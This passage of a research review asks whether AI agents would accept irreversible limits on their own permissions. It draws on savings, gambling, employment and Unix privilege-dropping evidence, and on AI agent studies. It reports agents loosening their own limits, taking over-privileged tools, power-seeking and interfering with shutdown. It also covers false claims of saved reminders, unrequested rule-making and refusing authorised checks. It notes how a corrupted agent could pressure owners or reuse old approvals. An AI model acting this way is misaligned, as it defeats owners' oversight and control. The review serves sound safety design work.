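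This fits John's finding that people who better understood their own time-inconsistency were less likely to take the account, but chose higher penalties and failed less often if they did. Accepting a commitment is therefore not good evidence that a person understands what it will do. Suchy and Toussaert (2024), in *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, cite recent evidence that some demand for commitment may come from mistakes. Coutts and Toussaert (2025), in *Beliefs about Choice Reversals*, add that people's expectations of their own behaviour do not seem to predict whether they want commitments. They suggest that a single prediction may leave out relevant doubts, since a person can expect to keep to a plan and still see a large chance of breaking it.

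An AI agent can make John's mistake without having human self-control problems. If the invoice agent underestimates how strongly a planted message would push it to send a payment, it may choose a fee for restoring its permission that is too low to stop it. A one-way limit avoids this problem because no amount of later pressure restores the permission, but it can still be the wrong limit. In the group with the withdrawal limit, 79% of those who took the account deposited nothing more, and some had locked up their opening balance indefinitely by choosing a target amount they were not saving towards.

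### Paying to keep options open

People sometimes pay to keep options that have no value to them. In *Keeping Doors Open* (2004), Shin and Ariely had participants play a computer game with three doors to three rooms. Clicking inside a room paid a small random sum, while clicking on another door moved the player there but paid nothing. Players had a fixed number of clicks, so each move cost them a payment. For some players, all three doors stayed available. For others, a door shrank whenever they clicked elsewhere and disappeared permanently after 15 clicks without a visit.

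In the first experiment, all three rooms paid 3 cents a click on average, so players could earn the most by picking one and staying. Players whose doors could vanish changed rooms 16.7 times on average, compared with 7.5 times for players whose doors stayed open. Changing rooms cost the first group 14% of their possible earnings and the second group 8%.

These players did not know the payments in advance, so some of their moves could have been a sensible search for a better room. Shin and Ariely tested this in a second experiment by letting some players practise first and telling others that the rooms had the same average payment. Both groups moved less than players who got neither, but vanishing doors still increased movement by a similar amount. The effect also persisted in a third experiment, in which players paid 3 cents for each move on top of losing a click.

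The fourth experiment is the most relevant to one-way limits. Some players could bring back a vanished door, either for free or for a fee of 6 or 30 cents. When restoration was free, players lost nothing by letting a door disappear, because they could restore it and enter the room with a single click, the same as with an ordinary door.

| What happened to neglected doors | Average number of moves |
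|---|---|
| They stayed available | 6.1 |
| They vanished, and players could restore them free | 10.4 |
| They vanished, and players could restore them for 6 cents | 13.0 |
| They vanished, and players could restore them for 30 cents | 12.1 |
| They vanished for good | 12.8 |

In Shin and Ariely's experiment, players who could restore lost doors for free still switched doors significantly more often than players whose doors stayed available, and not significantly less often than players who lost doors permanently. Option value cannot explain this, because free restoration preserves every choice. The researchers conclude that people dislike seeing an option disappear, even when they can get it back.

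This reluctance can be less wasteful outside the game. Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, repeated the experiment with students playing slot machines in imaginary casinos. When the students expected a machine's payments to stay the same, the threat of losing access to the other rooms raised the average number of moves from 5.5 to 8.9. The threat had a larger effect when they had heard a false rumour that machines paid less the longer someone used them. Alternatives would be worth keeping if payments did decline in this way.

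An agent that maximizes expected utility would treat a vanished door that it could restore for free exactly like an open one. Shin and Ariely's results therefore provide little evidence about how such an agent would respond to a one-way limit. They are more relevant to people who set limits for themselves or their companies. Promising these people that they can reverse a limit may reduce their reluctance to set it by less than the theory of option value predicts.

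Scott and Williams (*In Goal Pursuit, I Think Flexibility Is the Best Choice for Me*) found that people usually chose rigid plans for others but were more likely to choose some flexibility for themselves. Many thought flexible plans were less effective but more pleasant. If owners of AI agents think the same way, they may impose stricter limits on an agent than they would accept for their own work.

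### Gamblers who ban themselves

Self-exclusion from gambling is closer to a one-way limit than a savings account is. A gambler asks a casino, website or regulator to bar her, and usually cannot cancel the ban at will. *Self-exclusion from gambling*, a comparison of several countries and states, lists terms of 6 to 24 months in Victoria, Australia, and 12 to 60 months in Massachusetts. Finland and Sweden offer "permanent" bans, but a gambler can ask to end one after a year.

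Gamblers who can choose the length of a ban do not agree on how long it should be. *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion*, a survey of online gamblers in Sweden, included 65 people who had excluded themselves:

| Length of exclusion | Share of self-excluders |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 23% |
| 3 months | 26% |
| 6 months | 22% |
| At least 1 year | 26% |
| Uncertain or no answer | 3% |

About 70% had chosen six months or less, although longer bans were available. Bans in *Self-Exclusion among Online Poker Gamblers* were longer, averaging 614 days, but 30% of people excluding themselves for the first time chose a short one. These people were younger than the rest and spent more time and money on gambling, so the gamblers with the most to gain from a long ban did not always choose one.

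A gambler who chooses a short ban may want only a month's break, so the choice doesn't prove that permanence deterred him. Interviews give more direct evidence about motives. In *‘We are not the ones to blame’*, a study of gamblers and gambling providers in Germany, interviewees said that an unlimited ban that was very hard to revoke put people off and was one reason few excluded themselves. Some thought a one-year ban was easier to accept. But two of the gamblers who made that argument later said they favoured an unlimited ban. One said a year would not cure him, though he also wanted it to be possible to reverse the ban eventually.

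A one-year gambling ban may persuade more people to enrol than a five-year ban, but protect each of them for less time. Suppose 100 gamblers would accept a one-year ban, 40 would accept a five-year ban, and nobody renews. The shorter ban gives 100 years of protection in total and the longer one gives 200. If half of those still enrolled in the shorter ban renewed each year, it would give about 194 years of protection over five years. Comparing enrolment alone would therefore exaggerate the benefit of shorter bans.

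GAMSTOP, Great Britain's national self-exclusion scheme for online gambling, tries to reduce this loss. IAGR's *Rethinking self-exclusion and its role in gambling harm reduction* describes the scheme's five-year option, which renews automatically unless the user opts out.

The gamblers' ambivalence is relevant to the invoice agent only if the agent also expects a lasting problem with its later choices. A gambler chooses a long ban because she expects the temptation to return. An agent that expects its developer to fix a security flaw next month has good reason to choose a short limit, even if it takes the present danger seriously.

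### Employers who find it costly to dismiss people

Firms provide evidence about irreversibility that doesn't depend on present bias. When the law makes dismissals expensive, hiring is partly irreversible, so employers may hire and dismiss fewer people.

Economists have disagreed about whether dismissal costs affect hiring or firing more. Bentolila and Bertola (1990), in *Firing Costs and Labour Demand*, modelled a firm facing uncertain demand, using figures for four European countries. They found that dismissal costs affected firing more than hiring and slightly raised average employment in the long run.

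The invoice agent's two-period example shows why the effects can differ in size. A fee of 1 for lifting the limit lowers the value of tightening by only 0.4, but lowers the value of loosening by the full 1 once bad news has arrived. Similarly, an employer gives a dismissal cost less weight when hiring, because it may never have to pay, but faces the full cost when it wants to dismiss someone.

The result for employment can reverse when a model covers the whole economy. *Job Turnover and Policy Evaluation* (Hopenhayn and Rogerson, 1993) allowed wages to adjust and firms to open and close. In the model, a tax on dismissals equal to a year's wages reduced employment by about 2.5%. The tax kept workers in firms that no longer had much use for them, which made labour less productive and hiring less attractive.

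Kugler and Pica (2008), in *Effects of Employment Protection on Worker and Job Flows*, studied a 1990 Italian reform that made unfair dismissals more expensive for firms with fewer than 15 employees but left the rules for larger firms unchanged. After the reform, hiring and worker departures both fell at small firms relative to larger ones. The change was greater in industries where employment fluctuated more, as option value theory would predict.

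The evidence on dismissal costs applies better than the other human evidence to an agent with stable goals, because an employer can respond to these costs without distrusting its own later choices. If one-way limits work like dismissal costs, they could raise or lower the number of restricted agents, just as irreversible investment can raise or lower the capital of the firm in Abel and Eberly's model. The comparison is imperfect because firms that face dismissal costs have other reasons to hire, while an agent may have no reason to adopt a limit at all.

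## Do today's AI agents avoid restricting themselves?

Nobody yet knows whether irreversibility deters AI agents from limiting themselves the way it deters some savers and employers. Most of today's agents run on large language models, programs that developers train on text and then train further to follow instructions and use software tools. There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers let such an agent choose whether to limit itself and varied whether it could undo the limit. The nearest studies, from 2025 and 2026, are about how agents handle contracts, permissions, plans and promises.

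### Agreeing to be bound

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to offering a one-way limit. Two copies of a model play a board game in which a player must use a chip of a square's colour to enter it, and on many boards at least one player needs the other's chips. Players can promise to use their chips for each other's moves, but they can break these promises. In some games, they can first negotiate a contract that the software enforces and they cannot renegotiate.

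The six models accepted contracts 86% of the time on average. The exception was Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, at 67%. Without contracts, Haiku 4.5 broke only 1% of its promises, compared with an average of 32%, so two copies of it had less to gain from enforcement.

These models were clearly willing to be bound, but the experiment doesn't show whether permanence discouraged them, because it didn't offer them a contract they could cancel. They also saw the whole board before negotiating, so they had little to learn by waiting, and option value gave them little reason to hold back.

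Other agents have preferred to avoid enforcement. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which agents chose between a group that punished free-riders and one that didn't. Models trained to reason at length chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o joined the group with punishment and cooperated. An agent that plans to free-ride would dislike even a reversible restriction, so this choice also doesn't show whether irreversibility discourages agents.

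In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery, write rules for the group as short computer programs and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, the whole group survived 22.5 percentage points more often if agents could make rules this way. When there were too few fish for everyone, the advantage disappeared. The agents proposed rules that would have saved the group, including some that expelled members, but voted those rules down.

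### Keeping and using permissions

An agent that restricts itself has to judge which permissions it can give up. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tests this judgment by asking models to list the file permissions needed for each of 120 programming tasks. Leading models often left out permissions the task needed and included others it didn't. With more reasoning time, they still made these errors, but each model erred more consistently in its own direction, either too broad or too tight. A model that makes such mistakes would often set a permanent limit that turned out to be wrong, whether or not it foresaw the problem.

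Agents also use more power than they need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 tasks, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six tools could do the job, but the first call to an ordinary tool returned a temporary error. Six models used a powerful tool in over 30% of tasks before trying all the ordinary ones. GPT-5.2 did so in under 10%, but more often as the errors accumulated. It chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

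Some of this may be inattention. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with labels showing how much authority each tool carried. The labels cut premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, but irrelevant labels in the same format did not reduce it. If an agent overlooks how much authority it is using, it may not be keeping that authority for its option value.

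Some agents can edit the settings that define their own limits. In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, Hossain and Mahmud (2026) gave a frontier model 72 requests. Half named a protected setting, and the rest only described a goal that changing one would help achieve. With no safeguard in place, the model loosened a limit in 25 cases. They describe the cases where the user named no setting as compliance rather than initiative, because loosening the limit was the shortest way to do what the user asked. None of the requests gave the model a reason to tighten a limit.

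*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) varies irreversibility, but for purchases rather than self-imposed limits. Sixteen models shopped for clothes and hotel rooms under instructions that ranged from cautious to permissive. They held back from non-refundable hotel bookings 81% of the time under cautious instructions and 10% of the time under permissive ones. Irreversibility can therefore deter these models, but how strongly depends heavily on their instructions.

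### Instrumental goals and shutdown

If agents valued open options for their own sake, they might also gather resources or resist shutdown without being asked. Recent tests in realistic settings have found little of this. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models office-style computer tasks that each had an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking another team's resources. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two models accounted for two thirds of those cases. Blocking the approved procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

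*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven leading models on 2,800 system-administration tasks and estimated power-seeking rates of 0 to about 5%, depending on the model. The models showed more resistance to changes in their goals. Earlier studies reported that models often interfered with their own shutdown during simple maths tasks, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a follow-up that traced much of this to ambiguous instructions.

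Low rates of power-seeking are weak evidence of whether agents would accept permanent limits, since an agent can keep a permission it already holds by doing nothing. A model could score zero on both tests and still decline every permanent limit.

### Settling on a plan and staying with it

The irreversibility effect requires an agent to leave a decision open while it learns. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs that agents commit to a decision too early. They ran a Llama model ten times on each of 100 research questions and compared its internal activity across the runs. When the activity at the fourth step was more similar across a question's runs, the runs also tended to be closer in length (a correlation of -0.35 between similarity of activity and variability in length).

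Much of that relationship arose because the runs had retrieved the same documents. It disappeared on the hard questions. Confident but wrong runs also looked much like correct ones. Mehta and Datta conclude that their measure detects stable behaviour but cannot show that an agent committed too soon.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines single decisions and finds that agents typically settled on an action about halfway through their written reasoning, after switching preference six times on average. Agents therefore do keep their options open for a while within one decision, but that is a different skill from waiting a month to see which suppliers a firm signs.

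Irreversibility also matters only to an agent that would change course after bad news. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's o4-mini would do so in 6,500 trials. In one experiment, the model played an executive who had backed one of two company divisions and now had another $20 million to divide between them. When the division it had backed did badly, the model gave that division only $4.65 million on average. It gave slightly more, $5.18 million, when a predecessor had made the original choice. People, by contrast, tend to put more money into failures they are responsible for.

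When two copies of the model decided together as equals, they stuck with the failing choice in 99.2% of cases, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other only advised. In another experiment, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for two decades, and it gave that division 69% of the money on average. That figure is harder to interpret because the executive also held stock options tied to the division, and so had a selfish reason to support it.

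These results suggest that if the invoice agent tends to persist with its choices, a reversible limit may be no better for it than a permanent one. In the two-period example, a reversible limit that the agent would never lift is worth only 1.4, the same as a permanent one. A pair of stubborn agents that foresaw their own stubbornness would have no reason to prefer the reversible limit.

### Promises about later sessions

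To weigh a permanent limit, an agent must correctly predict what will still be in force after its current session. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Commitments* that small models often get this wrong. They sent 293 requests such as "remind me to pay rent tomorrow" to assistants that could not act until the user wrote again. Four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters promised something impossible, or reported having done it, in 45.9% of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%.

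Telling the small models that they ran only when the user sent a message cut their failure rate to 25.0%. When a scheduling tool was available, the same kind of explanation didn't change the failure rate. When the small models had a memory tool, they falsely claimed in 10.4% of their replies to have saved something. An agent could likewise say it had given up its payment permission when it hadn't used the command to do so.

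### Agents that add restrictions unasked

spacebrr's *the agents were writing their own rules. we didn't ask them to* (2026), a post by a developer who runs a group of AI agents, reports the opposite of reluctance. The agents could edit the standing instructions that each of them read on starting up. Over 30 days they made dozens of additions, all of them restrictions. One, for example, reserved technology choices for humans. The developer thinks that training had taught the agents to regret doing too much. Each agent also started without any memory of the others' reasons, so none of them noticed the rules piling up.

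This is an anecdote about a single system, from someone promoting a product built on it. The restrictions were also reversible, since the agents could have deleted them. But deleting a rule was risky because an agent could not easily tell whether a person or another agent had written it.

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in files that guide coding agents, across 1,867 software projects. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime. The older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it individually, and about two thirds of the instructions that disappeared did so when someone rewrote most of a file at once. Chakrabarti argues that people and agents forget why they added an instruction and then don't dare remove it.

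A controlled experiment supports this explanation. AI maintainers revised a set of instructions over 51 rounds, each working only from what the previous one had left. Without notes explaining the instructions, the sets ended up 211% larger than the reference set, while with notes they were 1% larger and worked equally well. In a shorter version without notes, the excess was 68% for the weakest maintainer, Haiku 4.5, and 572% for the strongest, Opus 5.

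An instruction that nobody dares to delete is partly irreversible, so a maintainer that valued keeping its options open should have added fewer of them. But the instruction sets grew most when deletion was riskiest. Irreversibility may still have discouraged additions, because the sets also grow when fewer instructions are removed. For the same reason, Abel and Eberly's firm could end up with more capital despite buying more cautiously. Chakrabarti also counted all instructions, including many that restrict nothing.

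Accumulated experience can also make agents less cautious, so agents that write their own guidance don't reliably become more restrained. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes agents that stored lessons only from harmless tasks but soon became easier to lead into unsafe actions. None returned to its original level of safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) likewise reports that safety declined as agents built up memories.

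### Why a trained model may depart from the calculation

Training can make agents habitually cautious. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), researchers asked coding agents to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice refusing access. Claude Code agents declined even when their instructions said that the owner had authorised the check. Learned caution doesn't predict which way an agent will err when offered a permanent limit. An agent in the habit of declining might accept the limit too readily, but one that has learned to be careful with irreversible actions could see accepting it as irreversible and refuse.

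Obedience could outweigh both tendencies. Hossain and Mahmud's model loosened its limits because that served the user's request, and it would presumably have tightened them if that had served the request. The wording of the request affects such an agent's choice more than whether the limit is permanent.

Option-value calculations also assume fairly stable attitudes to risk and time. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models have measurable default attitudes to risk, but their choices shift with the framing of the options. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports extreme and inconsistent present bias in the Qwen3 family. Such an agent might accept a limit described as "giving up payments" and reject the same limit described as "losing payments", without planning ahead in either case.

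Finally, an agent may not care about later sessions. If the invoice agent cared only about the current month, it would count a gain of 1 from tightening and no loss, so it would tighten permanently at once. If the limit made this month's work slightly harder, it would refuse, however much the firm would gain later. Irreversibility would not affect its decision in either case.

### An experiment that would answer the question

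The two-period example can serve as a test. Each agent would handle payments for a simulated firm and be offered the chance to give up its permission to make them. The tasks, the risks and the benefits of being restricted would be the same for every agent. Random assignment would determine whether an agent could restore the permission freely, for a fee, or never.

An agent that calculated option value would tighten the limit immediately if restoring the permission were free or cost 1, and would wait if restoring it cost 4 or were impossible. In another group, the limit would be permanent, but the agent would learn nothing about its suppliers before having to decide next month. It should then tighten now, because waiting would bring no new information. This group would distinguish an agent that values learning from one that merely avoids anything labelled "permanent".

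| What drives the agent | Limit it can lift freely | Permanent limit, news next month | Permanent limit, no news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option value | Tightens now | Waits | Tightens now |
| Dislike of permanence | Tightens now | Holds back | Holds back |
| A habit of restricting itself | Tightens now | Tightens now | Tightens now |
| Concern for this session only | Tightens now | Tightens now | Tightens now |

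An extra offer would distinguish the last two kinds of agent. Suppose the agent must accept a reversible limit today or not at all, and being restricted would make it lose 1 this month instead of gaining 1. Accepting is still worth 1.4 overall. An agent in the habit of restricting itself would accept, while one that cared only about the current session would refuse.

A longer version, with perhaps ten permissions and twelve monthly sessions, could measure how often agents restrict themselves, how early they start and how many permissions they give up. It should also count the permissions still given up at the end, because a one-way rule can lead agents to restrict themselves less at first but more later. Researchers should repeat it under cautious, neutral and permissive instructions, because such instructions strongly affected the shopping agents.

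The earlier studies suggest several precautions. Researchers should ask each agent what will happen to the permission after the session, and separately analyse the agents that misunderstand. They should take their results from the permission records, not from what the agent reports. The descriptions of the limits should match in length and tone. Some versions of the experiment should convey the payoffs through past invoices and incident reports, since a capable model that sees every number may just do the arithmetic, which would reveal little about how it behaves at work.

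Detecting a drop from 50% to 40% in the share of agents that restrict themselves would take roughly 390 independent runs in each group. Repeating a few scenarios many times would not be enough. Hossain and Mahmud ran six requests of each type six times and judged that the 36 results for each type carried little more information than six independent ones.

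## Can a limit bind without discouraging agents from adopting it?

Designers can make a one-way limit easier to accept by changing who may loosen it, how long it lasts or what the agent gets for tightening it. Most of these changes also help an agent that has gone wrong.

### Loosening by the principal

In the two-period example, the invoice agent tightens at once if it thinks the firm's owner is at least 50% likely to lift the limit after bad news. That chance cuts its expected loss from 2 to at most 1, the first month's gain.

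The owner has to be quick as well as willing. If the loss builds up evenly over a 30-day month, an owner who grants 70% of warranted requests but takes ten days to grant each one prevents only 47% of the expected loss, so the agent would wait. It would also wait if it had no reason to expect the owner's help. The owner may therefore need to announce in advance when the limit will come off, and keep to what was announced.

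The remaining protection depends on which requests the owner approves. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of being corrupted by next month, in which case it will ask for the permission whatever the news and misuse it, causing a loss of 20. An uncorrupted agent asks only after bad news.

| Arrangement | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Wait for news before tightening | 0.16 |
| Tighten now, and the agent can lift the limit itself | 1.16 |
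| Tighten now for good | 1.40 |
| Tighten now, and the owner approves 93% of all requests | 1.18 |
| Tighten now, and the owner approves 93% of sound requests and 10% of corrupted ones | 2.87 |

Users of a coding agent approved 93% of its prompts, according to the vendor. If an owner approves requests that freely, requiring their approval to lift a limit is hardly better than letting the agent lift it alone. But if the owner can tell sound requests from corrupted ones, a limit that requires approval is worth about twice as much as a permanent one.

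An agent that wants its permission back can mislead or pressure the owner. It can exaggerate the need, or create one by leaving bills unpaid until a supplier threatens to stop deliveries. Parkinson and colleagues suggest showing the owner an explanation built from facts the permission system holds, such as the task and the agent's earlier requests, because a planted instruction may control the agent's own account. An agent can also wear the owner down with repeated requests. In their simulated attack, the system merges these, so the owner sees one request for 22 private code repositories during a task that only involves summarising reported problems.

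An agent can also get around the limit by using old approvals. In an example from *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a user tired of prompts lets an agent email a brochure, and the agent later uses the same permission to send out sensitive files. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) measures how many actions go through without a new approval after a run of harmless tasks, when the same actions would need approval in a fresh session. The number depends on how broadly a system reuses each approval and how closely later actions resemble earlier ones.

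The agent must also be unable to change the setting. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends testing this by trying to change the permission rules once with the person's credential and once with the agent's. Only the first attempt should succeed.

### Limits that expire

If the limit ends when the news arrives, the agent collects the first month's gain and then chooses freely. Tightening now is then worth 3.4, the same as if the agent could lift the limit at will. Tightening is worth less if the limit extends into the second month, and it is no better than waiting if the limit covers half of that month.

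An agent that has gone wrong can wait for a temporary limit to end. A limit that lasts one session can stop an attack that ends with the session, such as a malicious instruction in a document, but not one that leaves a misleading note in the agent's memory for later sessions. The limit also fails if the agent can start a new session at will. In Parkinson and colleagues' scheme, an agent that has handled private data stays restricted until its session ends, even after it loses access to the data. Sessions begin only when an owner starts a task, and any sub-agents inherit the restriction.

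Designers can instead make the extra permission expire, so that a corrupted agent loses it by waiting. In Parkinson and colleagues' example, an agent can hold read permission for up to 60 minutes and write permission for up to 20. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) likewise recommends short-lived permissions for high-risk abilities, partly because an order to withdraw a permission may be slow to reach an agent working offline.

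### Loosening after a delay

Gambling regulators let customers lower a limit immediately but make them wait to raise it. The Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards*, in the version that took effect on 30 September 2026, requires British operators to apply a reduction immediately. An increase has to wait at least 24 hours, and the customer must then confirm it. In March 2027, Spain will introduce a limit covering all of a player's online accounts. BOE's *Real Decreto 520/2026* (2026), a decree in the country's official gazette, makes reductions immediate and delays increases by three working days.

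Short delays like these would barely deter the invoice agent. If the loss after bad news builds up evenly over 30 days, the agent's expected loss is 0.07 with a one-day delay and 0.47 with a seven-day delay. Tightening now is better than waiting as long as the delay is shorter than 15 days.

A delay protects well against a brief lapse, especially with the British requirement to confirm. An owner could copy that requirement by asking the agent to confirm its request in a fresh session, without the documents that prompted it. If the agent is still corrupted when the delay ends, the delay helps only if someone has noticed by then. If someone has a 30% chance of noticing each day, they would catch 30% of bad requests during a one-day delay and about 92% during a seven-day delay.

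People often loosen the limits they set for themselves when they can. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) followed 4,328 new customers of a gambling site, mostly slot players, for 90 days. Reductions to a deposit limit took effect at once, and increases took effect after a week. Of the 1,225 customers who set a limit, 399 later raised or removed it, while 74 lowered it without ever raising it. Every customer faced the same delay, so the trial doesn't show whether the delay discouraged anyone from setting a limit.

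### Tightening in small steps

Dividing a permission helps only if its parts differ. If every payment had the same prospects, the agent would avoid giving up a tenth of them for the same reason it avoids giving up all of them.

Suppose giving up large payments provides 0.8 of this month's gain of 1, because an attacker would target them, but causes only 1 of the possible loss of 5, because urgent bills are usually small. The expected regret from giving up large payments is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which is less than the gain of 0.8, so the agent gives them up at once. For small payments, the expected regret is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and the gain is 0.2, so the agent keeps them.

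The agent's expected payoff rises from 2.4 to 2.8, and the firm gets most of the protection immediately. A corrupted agent could still make many small payments, so the firm would also need to cap the total.

### Rewards and compensation

Like the insurer's discount, a reward for tightening has to exceed 1 if the offer lasts only this month, and 2.5 if it stays open. The owner can get the same result for less by compensating the agent after bad news. If the owner covers slightly more than 2.5 of the loss of 5, the agent's expected regret falls below the first month's gain, so it tightens now. The owner can leave this offer open because an agent that waits and tightens only after good news never collects. The compensation costs the owner about 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 on average, compared with 2.5 for the open-ended reward.

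Compensation could mean having someone on call to pay urgent bills. A corrupted agent could no longer send money itself, but it could report false emergencies to that person.

Rewards have a different weakness. An agent that wants the reward more than the limit will offer permissions it never uses or can easily replace. If the reward is access to something else, such as the records of a second bank account, a corrupted agent also gains something new to misuse.

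### Starting from the tightest setting

An agent that starts out restricted never has to choose to restrict itself. Defaults strongly affect whether people have limits at all. Ivanova and colleagues found that 45.0% of customers set a deposit limit when the site prompted them during registration, compared with 6.5% of those it didn't prompt. The review *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes an analysis of almost 50,000 gamblers in which only 1.31% used a voluntary limit.

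The Spanish decree will start every player with limits of €700 a day, €1,750 a week and €3,300 over four weeks, instead of only prompting players to set their own. Players can lower, raise or remove these limits. According to the decree, the measure would have reached fewer players if they had to take the first step themselves.

Getting more people to set limits does not necessarily protect them better. In Ivanova and colleagues' trial, customers who were prompted to set a limit lost about as much money as the others. They could choose any amount, and those who set a limit at registration were less likely to reach it (47%) than those who set one unprompted (74%).

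Parkinson and colleagues apply the same idea to AI agents. An agent starts with a few permissions and borrows others, paying for them by the minute from a budget. In their worked example, an agent repairing faulty software first borrows permission to read the code, then borrows permission to write once it knows what to change. It returns both when it finishes. This costs 93 units, while borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240.

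Agents that are reluctant to tighten their own limits can also be reluctant to hand permissions back. Parkinson and colleagues raise the price of repeated requests to slow down a hijacked agent, but this also makes it more expensive for an honest agent to return a permission it may need again. With their illustrative settings, an agent that has made one earlier request pays at most 25% more the second time, so it saves by returning a permission whenever the permission would otherwise sit idle for more than a quarter of the time the agent will later need it. A steeper increase would encourage agents to keep permissions they aren't using.

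The permissions an agent starts with can also change over time. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that an owner consider making a permission standard if the agent has borrowed it in enough recent tasks, and removing one the agent has stopped using. An agent that wanted more power could borrow permissions often, or use the ones it has just to keep them.

### Imposing limits from outside

An agent's reluctance to restrict itself doesn't matter if its owner or a developer sets the limit. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats an agent's level of autonomy as its developer's decision, and proposes that an outside body certify that level so that others can rely on it.

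But the person who sets the limit may know less than the agent. If the owner cannot tell which kind of supplier the firm has signed, the best option is to restrict the invoice agent throughout, which has an expected value of 1.4, compared with 0 for no restriction. Under a reversible limit, an agent that knew the kind of supplier and could act on it would get 3.4. The agent's knowledge is therefore worth 2 in this example, the same as the expected regret.

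The owner could ask the agent which permissions it still needs. But if the owner permanently removes whatever the agent says it can spare, the agent has to make the same calculation when it answers as when it decides whether to restrict itself.

### Unix privileges and pledge

Programmers have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. Many programs on Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux, need administrator powers for part of their work and are safer without them afterwards. In *Setuid Demystified*, Chen, Wagner and Dean explain how a program can give up these powers temporarily or permanently.

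A running program has three user IDs. The effective ID mostly determines what the program can access, the real ID identifies its owner, and the saved ID stores an earlier identity. The program can drop the administrator's powers temporarily by removing the administrator's ID as its effective ID but keeping it as its saved ID, so that it can restore those powers later. It drops them permanently by removing the administrator's ID from all three.

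The earliest versions of Unix gave programs no way to drop their privileges temporarily. Two later branches each added one, which made it practical for a program to run with fewer privileges when it didn't need them. But an attacker who takes over such a program can restore the privileges too.

Programs have also confused temporary limits with permanent ones. On the versions of Linux and Solaris that Chen and colleagues studied, a command called *setuid* changes all three of a program's user IDs if the program is using the administrator's powers, but otherwise changes only the effective one. A program that drops its powers temporarily and then uses this command to make the drop permanent therefore keeps the administrator's ID as its saved ID. On FreeBSD, the same command changes all three. An AI agent that mistook a temporary limit for a permanent one would be as reluctant to accept it as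 a permanent limit, but the agent's owner would be less protected.

On OpenBSD, a program that gives up abilities through the pledge call can never regain them. Programmers make this bearable by moving privileged work to the beginning. Beck's *Pledge, and Unveil, in OpenBSD* gives the example of *ping*, which tests whether another computer is reachable. It opens the special network connection it needs, drops the administrator's powers, and then pledges to use only a few basic abilities. Slides from OpenBSD (2017) call this method "hoisting" and describe it as moving late setup work earlier so that the program can accept a tighter pledge.

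For the invoice agent, hoisting reduces the loss after bad news. If the agent could pay next month's known bills before giving up its ability to make payments, and this cut the loss from 5 to 2, its expected regret would be 0.8 and it would tighten now. The firm would rely on the agent being sound while it made those early payments.

Some programs can't do all their privileged work early and then give up their privileges. O'Reilly's *Dropping Privileges in setuid Programs* gives the example of the Unix command for changing a password, whose last step is to write the new password to a protected file. Other programs don't know at the start what they will need. Beck describes *nc*, a general-purpose networking tool that begins with a broad pledge and narrows it once it knows which operation the user wants.

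Developers can also split a long-running program into separate processes. OpenBSD's clock-setting program runs as three processes: one talks to time servers, one looks up their addresses, and one can set the clock. According to a review on isopenbsdsecu.re, the main drawback of pledge is that programs need to be split this way.

A firm could divide its invoice agent in the same way. One part would read bills, and a much simpler part would pay those that matched an order. The first part would then lose little by permanently giving up the ability to make payments. If corrupted, it could still try to pass on false bills that looked correct.

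In all these cases a programmer decides what to give up, usually with a good idea of what the program will do next, and so has less to learn by waiting than an agent with varied tasks would. Programmers may still decline to pledge, since it is optional. The developer kees notes in *evolution of seccomp* that the system doesn't prevent a program that has never pledged from running.

### AI permissions that only shrink

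Most current schemes of this kind for AI agents reduce permissions when one agent hands work to another. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), an agent can read a confidential contract, rework it and send the result to the user or to internal systems. This agent creates a helper to format a summary. The helper can rework text and send it to the user, but cannot read further documents. If the first agent tries to let the helper send data to an outside web address, the system refuses.

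*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves that such limits hold along a chain of any length. If each agent passes on no more authority than it has, the last agent cannot have more than the first. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) builds this rule into the language administrators use to write policies, so that no policy can describe an expansion of authority.

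These schemes do little to discourage agents from adopting them, because the agent that delegates keeps its own permissions. If it gives a helper too few permissions, it loses nothing as long as it can create another helper. For the same reason, the schemes do not restrain the delegating agent if it goes wrong.

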